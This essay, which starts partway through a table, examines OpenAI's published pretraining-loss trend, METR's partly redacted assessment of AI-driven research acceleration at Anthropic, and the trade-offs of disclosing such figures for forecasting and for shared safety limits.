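| 1.2x | 3.6x |
| 1.5x | 17x |
| 2x | 128x |
| 3x | 2,187x |

It is more plausible that OpenAI's pretraining advanced very little before 2026 than that any company increased its effective compute 2,000-fold in a year. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which would take more than three and a half years at the fitted rate of 0.022 a year. So the first line averages a sharp early drop and a long plateau, and the sevenfold figure compares 2026 with an unusually slow period.

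### What the missing compute figures would settle

OpenAI did not say how much compute each model used. Loss can fall because the developer used more compute or used it better, and a plot of loss against time does not show which. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

The commenter gw thinks public information largely explains the bend (*gw's Shortform*, 2026). On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. Around March 2026 it released a model, code-named Spud, that OpenAI's Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition. OpenAI then had spare compute to scale up further. Outsiders estimate that the largest training runs last three to four months, and gw infers a gap of five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, which leaves enough time for another large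 run. gw calls this the null hypothesis and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

If gw is right, the rapid fall is a one-time recovery, and extending the line will overestimate future progress. If the fall came from better methods found with AI's help, it could continue or speed up. Pachocki thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably arrive as soon as 2027. Compute figures would help distinguish the two explanations, because gw's predicts a large increase in compute in 2026.

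Forecasters would also need to know the floor, the level that loss approaches as compute grows. With the same exponent of 0.15, reducing loss from 0.91 to 0.76 takes 7 times as much effective compute if the floor is 0.3, 21 times as much if it is 0.5, and 82 times as much if it is 0.6.

Some of the bend may come from the way OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artifact, though he doubts it himself. He also reports that OpenAI admits the held-out dataset is small. The tokenizer may also have affected the figures, since OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, the loss per token rises by about 5%, and a real improvement from 0.91 to 0.865 would be hidden. Correcting for an error of that size would make the earlier decline steeper and reduce the sevenfold ratio to about four. It is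 unclear whether OpenAI already made such a correction.

The text used to measure loss also matters. Raschka mentions that developers still have to work out how much code to include in the training mix. Adding more code should lower the loss on a codebase, even if the model improves less at everything else.

### Similar losses with different capabilities

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. A forecaster who followed only pretraining loss would have missed that gain.

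In 2026, OpenAI's loss fell much faster, but two capability indexes showed no matching change in trend. In a lightly reviewed note, METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they benefit from producing longer outputs, which could explain the gap (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI's record gives forecasters a few pairs of loss and capability, including mathematics at a loss of 0.76. But they come from one company's models, and the prediction for losses of 0.68 to 0.70 is OpenAI's own.

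Anthropic replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included the company's loss curve. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, led the 2020 study that produced OpenAI's allocation rule. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

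Pachocki had proposed such limits, under which each developer would stop at an agreed loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Lorica describes two of Anthropic's objections. Developers would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. A loss limit would also make published losses less useful to forecasters, because more of the progress would come from reinforcement learning, which loss does not measure.

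### Anthropic's rate of progress, with most of the evidence removed

Many developers use AI to do AI research, and forecasters want to know how much this speeds up progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses that question with unusual access to Anthropic's internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

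METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It based this conclusion partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Measure | Speed relative to the earlier period |
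|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2x |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Anthropic's index under other methods of analysis | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Index with models from all developers included | 1.4x |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this judgment substantially uncertain.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. It removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its broad conclusions, say that Anthropic had made redactions and explain whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

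Outsiders can check the rate of progress better than its cause. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, that Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 is visible in the public version of the index. OpenAI's models had accelerated by a similar factor in 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's acceleration couldn't be the same change a year later, caused by large-scale reinforcement learning rather than by AI help with research.

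If a new training method doubled the rate of progress once, progress would continue steadily at the higher rate, but if AI is speeding up its own development, the rate could keep rising. METR saw internal data on this question that the public did not. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so releasing it might not have settled the dispute, but other researchers could have judged it for themselves.

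### What a competitor could do with the figures

| | GPT-4 report | OpenAI's loss record | METR's assessment of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level reached | Benchmark scores and loss on private code | Loss on private code | Scores on a capability index |
| Speed of progress | Not given | Change in loss over time | About twice the earlier rate |
| Means | Not given | Not given | AI assistance, with few details |
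| Main gap for forecasters | Absolute compute | Compute and the floor | Most of the evidence about causes |

None of the three lets a competitor skip a sweep or copy a training method. A competitor also cannot test its own models on OpenAI's private code to find out which company is ahead. It learns more from the direction and timing of the change. Developers may not recheck a question that looks settled, as happened with Kaplan and colleagues' allocation rule, but a company that concluded in 2025 that pretraining was no longer worth much investment now has a reason to reconsider.

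That hint is less useful to a company that runs its own scaling experiments, since those already show whether its loss is still falling. Pachocki acknowledges that the figures show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but he considers the need for shared safety measures more urgent.

### The cases for publishing and withholding

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hopes that the figures will help developers agree on common limits. Ajeya Cotra of METR wants other companies to publish theirs because perplexity is a natural measure to track and build limits around. Mowshowitz, who quotes both, calls on Anthropic, Google and others to do the same, even if losses cannot yet be compared between companies. He thinks the trend within one family of models matters most at first.

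Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, asks for data on algorithmic progress to help determine whether AI could improve its own software fast enough to accelerate progress without more hardware. He guesses that companies already measure algorithmic progress every few months. If so, publishing the measurements would take little extra work. Forecasters would benefit a lot, because Epoch AI found that estimates from public data are very uncertain.

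OpenAI in 2023 and Anthropic in 2026 both cited competition as a reason for withholding details, and OpenAI also cited safety. Anthropic's concern that its information could speed up other developers is understandable for evidence that shows which methods work, but much weaker for a general statement about the pace of progress.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. It is hard to see how publishing Anthropic's uncertainty would have helped a competitor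 train a better model.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold.

### Ways to publish part of the information

OpenAI could plot its recent losses against compute as a multiple of GPT-4's, as it did in 2023. Forecasters could then see how much of the fall in loss came from more compute. Suppose the older trend predicts a loss of 0.80 at 20 times GPT-4's compute, and a new model trained with that much compute reaches 0.76. The difference of 0.04 would come from better methods or data. Competitors would learn the size of the improvement, which gives them a target, but they would still have to work out how to achieve it.

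METR's chart of Anthropic's progress identifies some models only by number, but outsiders can still guess what they are. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, noticed that two of them share dates with public models and inferred that each was a different version of the same pretrained model as its public counterpart. Their scores differ from those of the public models by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at METR's fitted rate. dprkay also guessed from the date and high score of a third that it belongs to Anthropic's Mythos family. A developer that wants to hide a model's identity may also have to make its date less precise.

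Losses published after a delay reveal little about a company's current methods but still help forecasters test their formulas. OpenAI published GPT-4's figure in the new series more than three and a half years after releasing the model. But a fixed delay of two years would have hidden the bend of February 2026 until 2028, too late for anyone using loss as a warning.

The right delay also depends on what competitors publish. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suspected that METR's unredacted report contained Anthropic's losses, though he had no inside information. Anthropic published its loss curve a month after METR's report, and Kaplan described this as responding in kind to OpenAI. If Calvin was right, information that had been too sensitive to publish became publishable within weeks, once a competitor had released its own.

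OpenAI recorded its HumanEval predictions before GPT-4 finished training and hoped this would become common practice. After training, a company can publish the prediction and the result together without disclosing the small runs used to make the prediction. Forecasters would learn how far ahead developers can predict performance, provided that companies also publish the predictions that fail.

To compare losses across companies, developers would need to use the same text and divide the total loss by the number of characters, since their tokenizers split text into different numbers of tokens. A public text could end up in the training data. An outside evaluator could avoid that by keeping the text private and testing each company's models under supervision, without the companies having to hand over weights or training details.

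Anthropic has given evaluators private access since at least 2025, when it shared both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). An evaluator with this access can find problems that would not show in a summary. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative answer. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence outside the report. From the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed.

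The public must then rely on the evaluator's judgment. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the October assessment but did get free use of the company's models. Because METR may disclose redactions, readers can at least see where evidence is missing. Forecasters can put METR's factor of two, with its range of 1.3 to 3, into a model, but they cannot refit the redacted data or use it to test nostalgebraist's explanation.
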